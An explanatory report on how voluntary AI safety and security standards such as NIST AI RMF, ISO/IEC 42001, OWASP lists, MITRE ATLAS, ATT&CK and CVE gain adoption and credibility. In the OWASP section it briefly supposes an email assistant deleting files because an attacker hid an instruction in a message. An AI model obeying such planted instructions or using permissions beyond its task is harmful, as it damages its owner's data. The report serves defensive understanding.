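# How voluntary technical standards for AI safety gain adoption and credibility

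## What are voluntary standards, and which ones cover AI safety?

A voluntary standard is a published set of rules or guidance for repeated use that no law directly obliges anyone to follow. Manufacturers use such standards to build shipping containers of the same dimensions. In computer security, they list common attacks, catalogue protective measures and explain how to run a security department. Over the past decade, several kinds of organisation have written similar documents for artificial intelligence (AI), some of which deal with the harm AI systems can do.

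*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by the Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi, adopts the formal definition of a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under this definition, a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, for "common and repeated use", and aims at the "optimum degree of order in a given context". A list of attacks that volunteers maintain on a website would not qualify without a recognised body's approval, however many people relied on it. The paper also mentions a wider definition that includes the work of business consortia and open-source communities. The wider definition is more useful for AI, because much of the guidance that developers consult comes from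 outside the formal bodies.

A document's wording determines how firmly it binds those who choose to use it. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), separates requirements, which contain "shall", from guidelines, which contain "should" or "may". An auditor can check whether an organisation did what a "shall" requires, whereas a "should" allows the organisation to do otherwise for good reasons. NTIA warned that guidelines do not amount to a compliance regime.

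### The vocabulary, with a locked office as the example

A threat taxonomy classifies the ways attackers can get at a system and the ways the system can fail or cause harm. For a small firm that wants to keep thieves out of its office, the taxonomy would group the ways a thief could get in, such as forcing the door, copying a key, following an employee through the entrance, or taking a job there. A control catalogue lists the possible protections, which security people call controls. The firm's catalogue might include a deadbolt, an alarm, and a register of who holds keys.

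A framework helps the firm decide where to begin, which neither list does. It organises risks, practices or controls. Its steps might be to put one person in charge, walk through the building, rank the weak points and deal with the worst, but it may contain nothing that an outsider could test.

A benchmark is a fixed test applied in the same way to every product, such as measuring how many minutes each lock withstands the same drill. The scores show how the locks compare only against that drill. A standard with requirements might state that the lock shall hold for ten minutes, or that the firm shall review its key register every month. The register rule belongs to a management-system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its products perform. Certification is a third party's formal statement that an organisation, product or process meets a stated standard,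 so an inspector can certify the firm's register reviews without testing its locks.

AI has a counterpart for each of these. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a draft threat taxonomy for machine-learning systems on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2026). MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes safety benchmarks for AI models. Because one fixed test cannot suit every use, NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

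### Adoption and credibility

Adoption is how widely people use a document. Credibility, for safety purposes, is whether its use is good evidence that a system is safe. A document can have either one without much of the other.

The largest AI suppliers have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for AI. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates. Each certificate confirms that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages AI and that the company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks. It does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude, and customers learn almost nothing from it about how often a model fails.

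The opposite case, in which a standard comes from a reputable body but few organizations use it, is more common among AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people who use them and people who work on rival documents. The interviewees credited the formal bodies with strong reputations and established procedures but described low uptake of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception. The study focused on fairness in large language models (LLMs), the type of AI system behind chatbots. ISO and IEC do have a specification on unwanted bias, which covers its sources, the statistics for measuring it and methods of treatment. Interviewees blamed the low uptake on weak incentives and an excess of overlapping documents. Sound procedure shows that many parties had the chance to object to a text, but not that the measures in the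 text work. The bias specification, for example, does not specifically address LLMs.

Adoption and credibility are both hard to measure. Roberts and Ziosi note that no public dataset records who has adopted which AI standard, so publishers rely on substitutes such as download counts. OWASP (2026), a community of security practitioners, reported more than 10,000 downloads of its latest list of LLM risks within 48 hours. This suggests interest, but some of those readers may have changed nothing in their software. On credibility, NTIA found that many standards describe how to measure a risk without setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable. Wider adoption cannot fix this, because an organisation can comply fully with such a standard while running a risk that its customers or the public would not accept.

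### Who writes the documents

Formal standards bodies are organisations with set procedures for reaching agreement. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an explainer from a British research institute, describes them as private non-profits made up mainly of industry members. ISO and IEC have worked on AI together since 2017 through a committee that has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi. Each country has one vote. The bodies draw authority from this procedure and from how governments use their standards. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards. The European Union goes further with a "presumption of conformity", which means that anyone who follows a recognised European standard is legally assumed to meet the requirements it covers.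 CEN-CENELEC, the paired European standards bodies, published the first standard meant to support the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk AI organise and document their quality controls, and the presumption begins once the European Commission formally recognises the text, CEPA reports. These procedures take time, and an ISO standard takes between 18 and 36 months.

Government institutes such as NIST write guidance they cannot enforce. Their credibility rests on a public mandate, technical staff, and the habit of publishing drafts for anyone to criticise. On 24 November 2026, for instance, NIST asked for comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US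 agencies to use in place of AI. The new term covers exactly the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, so "SI" in recent NIST titles does not refer to a new class of machine.

Industry consortia bring together companies that build or sell the technology. NVIDIA launched one of them, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July 2026, and the Linux Foundation took over its stewardship in September. On 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of shared risk definitions, evaluations and training methods that it developed with Microsoft and other alliance partners, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports. Another company, Artificial Analysis, already uses the underlying taxonomy in a public ranking of models. Consortia gain authority from their members'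 expertise and from their speed. Roberts and Ziosi found them quicker than the formal bodies and closer to the leading companies. That closeness is also a reason for caution, because members help write the tests for their own products.

In open communities, anyone with relevant knowledge can contribute, usually unpaid. The best known in software security is OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Hundreds of practitioners vote on which risks matter most for its large language model (LLM) list, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). No government mandates the list, but it is influential because practitioners recognise their own problems in it and can download it for free, whereas finished ISO standards must be bought.

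### AI security and AI safety

These authors use "protection" in different senses. AI security is the protection of AI systems from attackers. AI safety is the prevention of harm by AI systems, including harm that involves no attacker. If a hospital's AI system recommends a wrong dose although nobody has tampered with it, the system is secure but unsafe. A thief who copies a company's model has breached its security, even if the model has not yet hurt anyone.

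NIST is planning guidance along roughly this line. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants, distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST's incident-response guidance will probably have a Part A for cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B for the other harms. Misuse is hard to classify because it can involve a hostile actor without an attack on the AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing letters to deceive people.

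AI security and AI safety overlap most for agents, systems that can call tools and take actions by themselves. OWASP's 2026 list ranks "excessive agency" third. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes this as the risk from giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. For example, an email assistant with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones because an attacker hid an instruction in a message, or because it misread its owner's request. Removing the permission prevents both problems. The list also includes misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. Help Net Security reports that misinformation rose two places even though voters put it near the bottom, because it ranked near the top in records of real incidents. So a document written for security specialists already covers part of AI safety. Some other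 security measures are less useful for safety. Encrypting a model's files, for instance, does not correct its answers.

### The main documents for AI

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) has the broadest scope. It is for organisations of any size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. In a 2020 law, Congress ordered NIST to write the framework, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. *AI RMF 1.0* records that NIST first gathered views through a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The first part of the framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, with safety and security as separate items: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful biases managed.

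The second part, the Core, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a bank that adds a chatbot to its website would govern by deciding who answers for the chatbot and how much risk to accept. It would map by working out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, such as false advice about a mortgage. It would measure by testing how often that happens, and manage by ranking the problems and then fixing, restricting or withdrawing the chatbot. Govern applies across the whole organisation, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life.

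The framework does not specify what rate of false advice is too high for the bank, or which test to run. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, it cannot go into detail because it has to suit every technology and every application. NIST fills some of the gaps with profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular setting. It published one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. One change comes from the White House, which told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

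ISO/IEC 42001, whose first edition came out in December 2023, requires organisations to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. OWASP publishes a Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose current edition is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). It also publishes a separate Top 10 for AI agents, dated December 2025 (Real Python, *OWASP LLM Top 10*).

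MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) catalogues what attackers do to AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, groups the entries by tactic, or the attacker's aim at a given stage. The security company Expel (2026) counted 16 tactics in August 2026.

Frontier safety frameworks address AI safety most directly. Each is a published policy on severe risks from one AI developer's most capable models. Unlike the other documents, each framework is written and revised by the company that has to follow it, so there is no common version. Of all these documents, only ISO/IEC 42001 offers certification by an independent body, and its requirements cover the organisation's processes.

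| Document | Author | Object | Can an outsider test against it? | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Government institute | Management of AI risks of all kinds | Hardly: it sets no thresholds | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Formal standards bodies | An organisation's AI management | Yes, for processes; no, for model behaviour | Yes |
| OWASP Top 10 lists | Open community | Security risks of LLM applications and agents | Partly: testers can look for each weakness, but there is no pass mark | None |
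| MITRE ATLAS | Non-profit research organisation | Attackers' tactics and techniques | Partly: defenders can check which tactics they detect | None |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Individual AI developers | Severe risks from the most capable models | Depends on the developer's wording and on access to its models | None |

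## Why do organisations adopt standards that no law imposes?

Following a voluntary standard costs money even when the document is free. Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002), in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, put the average cost of certification to ISO 9000, a family of quality-management standards, at about $187,000 in 1996. Certification took between nine months and more than two years. Some studies found that it improved supplier relations and overall quality, while others found no gain in customer satisfaction or foreign sales. Even so, companies in 158 countries and territories had obtained more than 400,000 certificates by the end of 1999, up from 27,000 in 48 countries in 1993.

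### Who gains when a company adopts

Some standards need little outside pressure because each adopter benefits directly when others adopt them too. Interconnection standards, which let products or organisations work together, are an example. If two railway companies lay track of the same width, each can run trains to the other's stations. They may argue about which width to choose, but once they agree, neither gains by changing it. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes this as a coordination problem. Governments can often leave such problems to industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of Blu-ray and HD DVD, two rival disc formats whose contest gave governments little reason to get involved.

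An externality standard limits harm to others, so much of its benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. Abbott and Snidal compare this to the Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Suppose two factories draw water from a lake that they both pollute. A filter costs 100, and each filter saves each factory 60 in cleaning costs. If both install one, each pays 100 and saves 120. But either factory could do better by leaving out its own filter, since it would save 100 and lose only 60, so neither installs one and the lake stays polluted.

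Most AI safety standards are externality standards. A developer that tests its chatbot for dangerous advice pays for the tests, while much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the product. Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for AI interconnection standards, because one company's model seldom has to work with another's. That has begun to change with agents, which need to connect to outside tools and data. Anthropic released a standard for those connections, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and by April 2025 its competitors OpenAI and Google had both announced support for it. They gained access to tools that other people had already connected, whereas a company that copies a rival's safety test gets no similar benefit.

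### The adoption threshold

How much a company gains from adopting a standard can depend greatly on how many of its business partners have adopted it. Suppose adoption costs a company 100 and yields 20 by itself, perhaps from tidier records, plus 200 multiplied by the share of its partners who have also adopted. The company breaks even when 20 + 200 × share = 100, meaning 40% of its partners have adopted.

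| Partners who have adopted | Net gain with the partner benefit | Net gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −80 | −80 |
| 20% | −40 | −80 |
| 40% | 0 | −80 |
| 60% | +40 | −80 |
| 100% | +120 | −80 |

With the partner benefit, a standard can fail even when everyone would be better off if all adopted it, because the earliest adopters lose money. Once adoption passes 40%, each new adopter makes the standard more attractive to the rest. A government or a large company could therefore subsidise the early adopters and then stop paying.

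Without the partner benefit, adopting the standard costs the company 80 more than it returns, however many others adopt. A buyer could close that gap by offering orders that bring at least 80 in profit. An insurer could cut the premium by 80, or a law could create a 10% chance of an 800 fine for not adopting. The incentive has to last as long as the standard costs more than it returns, and it has to apply to every company, not only the first to adopt.

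Competing standards make the threshold harder to reach. If 80% of partners adopt a standard but split evenly among four incompatible ones, each has a share of only 20%, and joining any of them loses money. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and describes firms as unsure which standards and frameworks to follow.

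### Contracts with business partners

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is an externality standard that spread through contracts. If thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards bear much of the cost of fraud and replacement, so the shop might spend too little on security if left to decide for itself. In 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card companies agreed on common security rules for organisations that store, process or transmit card data.

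A shop usually accepts Visa cards through a contract with the bank that handles its card payments. Visa's rules bind the bank, which writes PCI DSS, the card industry's data security standard, into that contract. After a breach, the card company can charge the bank a penalty, which the bank can pass on to the shop. The bank can also stop handling the shop's payments. Few shops can afford to refuse cards, so the standard is nearly compulsory for them even where no law requires it. (Nevada law does require businesses that accept cards to comply.) The largest merchants undergo a formal assessment every year, while many small shops fill in a questionnaire about their own security.

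This arrangement works because the card companies want to reduce fraud and control something that shops need. AI developers seldom face such a partner. Large retailers have pushed standards onto their suppliers in other industries, but Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies in many different sectors use the same AI models, which leaves each customer with less power over the developer. To return to the invented figures, a customer who brings the developer a profit of 500 could easily insist on a measure that leaves the developer 80 worse off. If each customer brings a profit of only 10, at least eight would have to threaten to leave over the same measure.

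A few large buyers ask suppliers to meet a specific AI standard. Microsoft, for example, asks some suppliers of AI systems for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when it considers how the system will be used sensitive. This can spread the standard to companies that would not otherwise have paid for an audit.

### Governments as customers

ISO 9000 grew out of a quality management standard that the British Standards Institution published in 1979. When the first ISO 9000 certificates appeared in 1987, about 6,000 organisations in Britain already held certificates to the British standard. The British government supported the spread of ISO 9000 abroad, and the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted it as part of its plan for a single market. Some European directives then required companies to register their quality systems. Many governments also demanded certificates from their contractors,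 and several American agencies, including the Department of Defense and NASA, decided in the 1990s to accept them from suppliers.

To measure what drove this growth, Guler and colleagues compared the number of certificates in 85 countries each year from 1993 to 1998. They found that coercive pressure, meaning pressure from organisations that control money or orders others depend on, came mainly from governments and foreign multinationals. Certification also spread between countries that traded heavily with each other, and between countries with similar positions in world trade, where companies learned from their competitors or copied them to avoid losing business.

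Other studies support the trade explanation. *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, which covers 130 countries from 1995 to 2001, links adoption of ISO 9000 to exports to the European Union and to the local presence of multinationals. Country totals cannot show why a particular company sought a certificate, so surveys of firms are a useful check. *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* draws on a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries, and its results are consistent with certification spreading from customers to their suppliers across borders. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, found a similar pattern for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. In their panel of 108 countries over seven years, trade encouraged adoption when a country's main export markets had adopted the standard.

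These studies explain how ISO 9000 became so common, but its popularity is weak evidence that it improved quality. An exporter that needs a certificate to keep a European customer has good reason to get one even if its products stay the same.

Governments can use the same purchasing power for AI, which Faveri and colleagues call "the power of the purse". They found that most of the AI laws in American states dealt mainly with the public sector's own use of AI, and that many added new procurement requirements. In an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, among other things, to write contracts that stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. This protects the government as a customer but does little for people whom the same model harms elsewhere. To protect them, a government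 would have to ask for safety measures beyond those it needs for its own use.

### Insurance

An insurer that pays for accidents has a financial reason to care whether its customers prevent them. It can refuse to cover a careless company, charge it more, or make certain precautions a condition of the policy. For example, insurers that cover cyberattacks commonly ask whether a company requires proof of identity beyond a password. But to set a fair discount, an insurer needs to know how much a precaution reduces losses. That takes records of many past accidents, and the records for new AI systems are short.

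Some insurers have responded by declining to cover AI risks. Verisk, a company whose standard policy wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business that loses cover has a reason to be careful with AI, but the exclusion does not direct it towards any particular standard. Adopting one would restore cover only if an insurer agreed to provide it in return.

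In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which it combines with audits and insurance. An insurer that has to pay claims should want strict audits, but it also earns money by selling policies, so a customer would need to see several years of claims before treating its approval as strong evidence of safety. Insurance also works best for losses that somebody can trace and claim for. If a chatbot slightly worsens the medical decisions of a million people, few of them may discover it, and the insurer would have little reason to reward a company for preventing the harm.

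### Reputation and fear of regulation

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry and made stricter laws more likely. In 1989 the main American trade association for chemical makers launched Responsible Care, a programme in which member companies promised to follow shared codes for safety and environmental protection. The association did not at first require independent audits, and the programme had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

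King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership made a difference. They used a government register in which American plants report their releases of various toxic chemicals. The data covered about 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, both inside and outside the programme, from 1987 to 1996. Because larger plants release more, King and Lenox compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and industry, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals.

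Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. A shared badge can produce this result because the public could not easily tell a careful member from a careless one, so a careless company could enjoy the better reputation without paying for better equipment. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, and the register does not measure everything the codes covered, such as accident prevention, but the study is still strong evidence against treating membership as a sign of good performance.

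ISO 14001 had a better result than early Responsible Care. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than those without one, even after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. ISO 14001 certification involves an outside audit, which early Responsible Care lacked. The audit is a plausible reason for the better result, but the two programmes also had different members and rules, so the studies cannot show that the audit was the cause.

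### The case for private AI standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private consensus standards are the best available way to govern AI, though not necessarily an ideal one. They reach this conclusion by comparing standards with government regulation as it works in practice, including its delays and shortage of technical staff.

Part of Mueller and Yoo's argument is that developers learn about new risks before regulators do, and that a standards body can start work without waiting for a legislature. The EU, for example, drafted its AI Act around systems built for single purposes and had to rework the draft after ChatGPT became popular. Competition between standards also lets users discover what works. Mueller and Yoo cite Wi-Fi, which beat Bluetooth as a way to connect devices to local networks because it offered greater range and speed. And a private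 standard can cross borders more easily than a national law, so a company need not build a different system for each country.

The Wi-Fi example shows the argument's main weakness. People who chose the better wireless standard got a better connection themselves and could notice a bad one within minutes. A company that chooses a stricter AI safety standard may bear higher costs while strangers receive most of the benefit, and a weaker standard's failure may go unnoticed for years. Roberts and Ziosi make a related objection to using the internet as a model for AI. Newer, faster organisations did displace ISO in writing internet standards, but those were interconnection standards, which companies had their own reasons to make work. Companies have weaker reasons to cooperate on externality standards unless outsiders press them.

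Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that some AI standards, such as those against discrimination, impose costs without an immediate benefit to the company, and that AI depends less on worldwide uniformity than the internet does. But they argue that the threat of new regulation, existing law and public opinion already put enough pressure on companies to make up for these weaker incentives.

Mueller and Yoo argue that companies will adopt strict standards to keep governments from imposing something worse, and they cite research by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett that found support for this effect in corporate environmental policy. But the threat of regulation has to be believable, and hostility to federal agencies under the second Trump administration makes those agencies less likely to step in when a private standard proves too weak. Mueller and Yoo consider the same hostility a reason to recommend private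 standards, which need less government administration. Companies that sell in Europe face a more believable threat because the AI Act is already law there, but much of the pressure on them comes from the kind of regulation that Mueller and Yoo hope to avoid.

Existing law puts firmer pressure on companies to prevent ordinary harms. In the United States, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans must still obey anti-discrimination laws, and a developer whose carelessness injures someone may have to pay damages. Following a respected standard can help a company show a court that it took reasonable care, and some laws offer legal protection to those who follow a named framework. This gives companies a reason to adopt standards for harms that victims can recognise and prove. It works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a company worth $1 billion risks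 causing $100 billion of damage, it can lose at most 1% of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit will not make it spend as much on prevention as the danger justifies.

Mueller and Yoo imagine that companies leave an inclusive standards body and write a weaker standard elsewhere, while researchers and civil society groups stay and write a stricter one. They expect a public backlash against companies that choose the weaker standard. That would require the public to know that both standards exist and to understand which one protects people better. Responsible Care gives reason for doubt, because its members could share in a good reputation while some of them polluted more than their competitors. The price of ISO standards makes comparison harder still. ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs, and Mueller and Yoo criticise ISO and IEC for charging so much.

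Some of the work that matters most for safety has no customers. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, warned that market forces are too weak to spread standards for fundamental research and other activities far removed from a sale. A laboratory that trains an experimental model for its own researchers has no buyer to demand a certificate, and people outside may not know the model exists. Cihon concluded that AI researchers and outside groups would have to make a deliberate effort to get standards adopted for such work.

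## How did security's catalogues of flaws and attacks become common reference?

Two of the most widely used documents in computer security are catalogues. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each publicly known flaw in a software or hardware product. MITRE ATT&CK describes how attackers break into a network and move around inside it. Both are free, and most companies that rely on them do so by choice. Like interconnection standards, shared numbers become more useful as more people use them. An engineer who reads about a flaw in a government warning can look for its CVE number in a supplier's notice and in the results of her own tools.

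### From a spreadsheet to a public catalogue

In 2010 MITRE opened a research environment on part of its own office network. Researchers there assumed an attacker had already got in and looked for ways to detect him. One team imitated real groups of attackers while another tried to detect them. Both needed the same list of behaviours, the first to plan its attacks and the second to count how many it had caught. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first version of that list to September 2013. It started as an internal spreadsheet of 40 to 50 behaviours, according to TechTarget's *Mitre ATT&CK*.

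MITRE published the catalogue in May 2015, when it had nine tactics and covered only Windows office networks. MITRE later added Mac and Linux computers and cloud services, and built separate catalogues for mobile phones and industrial control systems. The main catalogue, called Enterprise, has grown as follows.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 96 | None |
| April 2018 | 219 | None |
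| July 2020 | 156 | 272 |
| October 2026 | 227 | 479 |

The number of techniques fell in 2020 because MITRE reorganised the list, in which some techniques were very broad and others described a single trick. MITRE cut the list from 266 techniques to 156 and put the narrower behaviours underneath them, according to its *Updates July 2020* (2020). The count therefore depends partly on how finely MITRE divides the entries. Version 20, the latest, came out on 13 October 2026 and has 15 tactics. Its additions include attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

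### From an incident report to a product test

ATT&CK describes an attack at four levels of detail. A tactic is the attacker's aim, a technique is a way of achieving that aim, a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, and a procedure is exactly what a particular attacker did. Like MITRE ATLAS, ATT&CK groups its entries by tactic.

Password theft on Windows shows how the levels fit together. A part of Windows called LSASS checks people's passwords and keeps some of their login secrets in memory. An attacker who can read that memory can use the secrets to log in elsewhere. The tactic is Credential Access, the technique is OS Credential Dumping (T1003), and the sub-technique is LSASS Memory (T1003.001). As an example of a procedure, Strom and colleagues describe how APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, used the Windows scripting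 tool PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and copy secrets from its memory.

Suppose a security company publishes a report on such a break-in. An analyst at MITRE first judges whether the source is reliable, for instance by checking its past record and whether other sources agree. The analyst then records only what the report supports. An example goes under T1003.001 if the report states that APT28 read the memory of LSASS, or under the broader T1003 if it states only that the group stole login secrets from the operating system. The group also used PowerShell and injected code into a running program, so the analyst follows the same procedure to add examples under two other techniques.

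A defender elsewhere can turn the entry into a detection rule labelled T1003.001. The rule might raise an alert whenever an unfamiliar program opens the memory of LSASS, with exceptions for antivirus software that does so legitimately. To test a security product, someone runs a password-stealing tool on a computer it protects and notes whether the product recorded the action, raised an alert or blocked it. The test carries the same label, so a customer can trace it back to the original break-in.

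MITRE ran an early test of this kind for the security company Endgame, imitating a group known as APT3. Endgame said its product stopped the imitation attack before any theft or damage would have occurred, according to Route Fifty's *MITRE's ATT&CK finds a home in the cybersecurity community*. MITRE later ran public rounds of tests with many vendors.

These links break if the labels change without warning. MITRE therefore gives each entry a number that stays the same when its name or description changes. When MITRE withdraws an entry, it keeps the old record in its data files and names the replacement if there is one. In April 2026, for example, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) listed an industrial entry called Default Credentials as replaced by a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. A company can use that record to relabel its old rules.

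### What gets into ATT&CK

Under MITRE's inclusion rule, someone should have seen attackers use a behaviour before it is added. MITRE relies mainly on public reports of real incidents, which keeps out attacks that work only in theory or that few attackers would bother with. It does not accept leaked or classified material as evidence about attackers, and it cites its sources so users can check them.

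The rule has exceptions. Strom and colleagues explain that most incidents never become public, so MITRE also considers private reports and circumstantial evidence. It can also include a behaviour that nobody has reported in a real attack, if researchers have published the method and attackers seem likely to copy it. In these cases MITRE uses its discretion, and outsiders have less evidence to check.

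Real use is also not enough to earn an attack a separate entry. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a badly built web form, is common in real attacks, but Strom and colleagues place it under the existing entry for exploiting a public-facing application. They ask, among other things, whether defenders would need different methods to detect or prevent the new behaviour. Someone who proposes an entry has to bring evidence and explain what it would add, so the two sides can argue about something more specific than whether a threat sounds serious.

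### How CVE numbers flaws

CVE began in 1999 and gives each flaw a number made up of a year and a sequence number. Before then, makers of security tools often had different names for the same flaw, so a customer with two tools could not easily tell whether they had found one problem or two. MITRE runs the programme with money from the US government and shares the numbering with "CVE numbering authorities", many of which are software makers that number flaws in their own products.

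The main test for a separate CVE entry is whether the flaw can be fixed independently of others. Two bugs in a program that need separate repairs each get a number. A bug in a shared component gets only one, however many products contain it. For example, CVE-2021-44228 is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that recorded activity in thousands of programs. The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes Log4j, is a numbering authority. When its first repair turned out to be incomplete, the remaining problem received a second number, CVE-2021-45046. A flaw can enter CVE before anyone has used it in an attack, which is not true of most entries in ATT&CK.

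Software makers print CVE numbers in their security notices. Scanners can look for flaws on a company's computers by comparing the installed version of each program with the versions that a CVE record lists as affected. The company can then use the CVE number to find the fix and to check later whether its staff installed it. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) notes that many security tools import CVE data automatically, so a poor record can cause errors in many places at once.

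The CVE programme is struggling to keep its records accurate. Numbering authorities had published more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September 2026, partly because AI helps researchers find flaws faster. A flaw may get a number almost immediately or only after weeks or months, depending on who handles it. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes the specialist Tom Alrich, who complains that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable software identifier. Without one, a scanner may not be able to match the flaw to the programs on a computer.

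### Why ATT&CK caught on

MITRE let companies use ATT&CK for free, including in products they sold. It was also a more acceptable host than any one vendor would have been, because it is a non-profit that sells no competing security product. Its advice on detection describes general methods rather than recommending brands. But these advantages already existed in 2015, when the release attracted little notice. Brian Kime, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told a 2020 conference that ATT&CK became the most popular framework of its kind in late 2017 or early 2018. Free access and a neutral host may have been necessary for adoption, but they cannot explain the delay.

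Use in products fits the timing better. By late 2017 the company AttackIQ was selling software that ran simulated attacks based on ATT&CK, and Endgame was using its MITRE test to support its claims. ATT&CK gave vendors a way to advertise and customers a way to compare products. Each company that labelled its alerts with ATT&CK numbers made the numbers more useful to customers who had bought other products. MITRE made this easier by publishing the catalogue in a standard data format, so vendors can load and update hundreds of entries without retyping them.

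The catalogue was also useful long before it was complete. When it listed 96 techniques, a security team could already use it to check which attacks on its Windows computers it would miss. Roberto Rodriguez, an analyst at the bank Capital One, scored the bank's risk for each technique and plotted the scores on a colour-coded chart called a heat map. He found areas that the bank had neglected and could show them to its managers. Strom and colleagues attribute the catalogue's acceptance to its basis in real attacks and to practical uses like these. They helped build it, so their view is informed but not independent.

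User conferences probably mattered less at the start, because MITRE held the first ATT&CKcon in October 2018, after the rise that Kime describes. The conferences give users a regular place to compare experience and hear about planned changes, which may help to keep them using ATT&CK. The seventh numbered edition was scheduled for 27–28 October 2026.

### How far companies use it

Many companies that adopt ATT&CK use only a small part of what it offers. In 2020 the University of California, Berkeley, and the security company McAfee surveyed security professionals about the catalogue's cloud section. 87% of respondents agreed that adopting it would improve their organisations' cloud security. But fewer than 20% had fully adopted ATT&CK in their daily operations, and 19% were skilled enough to automate their responses with it. Only 39% of companies combined records from their cloud services,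 networks and individual computers when they investigated a threat, although attackers often move between all three.

TechTarget, which reported these results, did not give the number of people surveyed, and McAfee had a commercial interest because it sold tools that could fill the gaps. The exact percentages may therefore be unreliable, and they are now six years old. The contrast between approval and use is still informative, since companies that took part in such a survey were probably more interested in ATT&CK than most.

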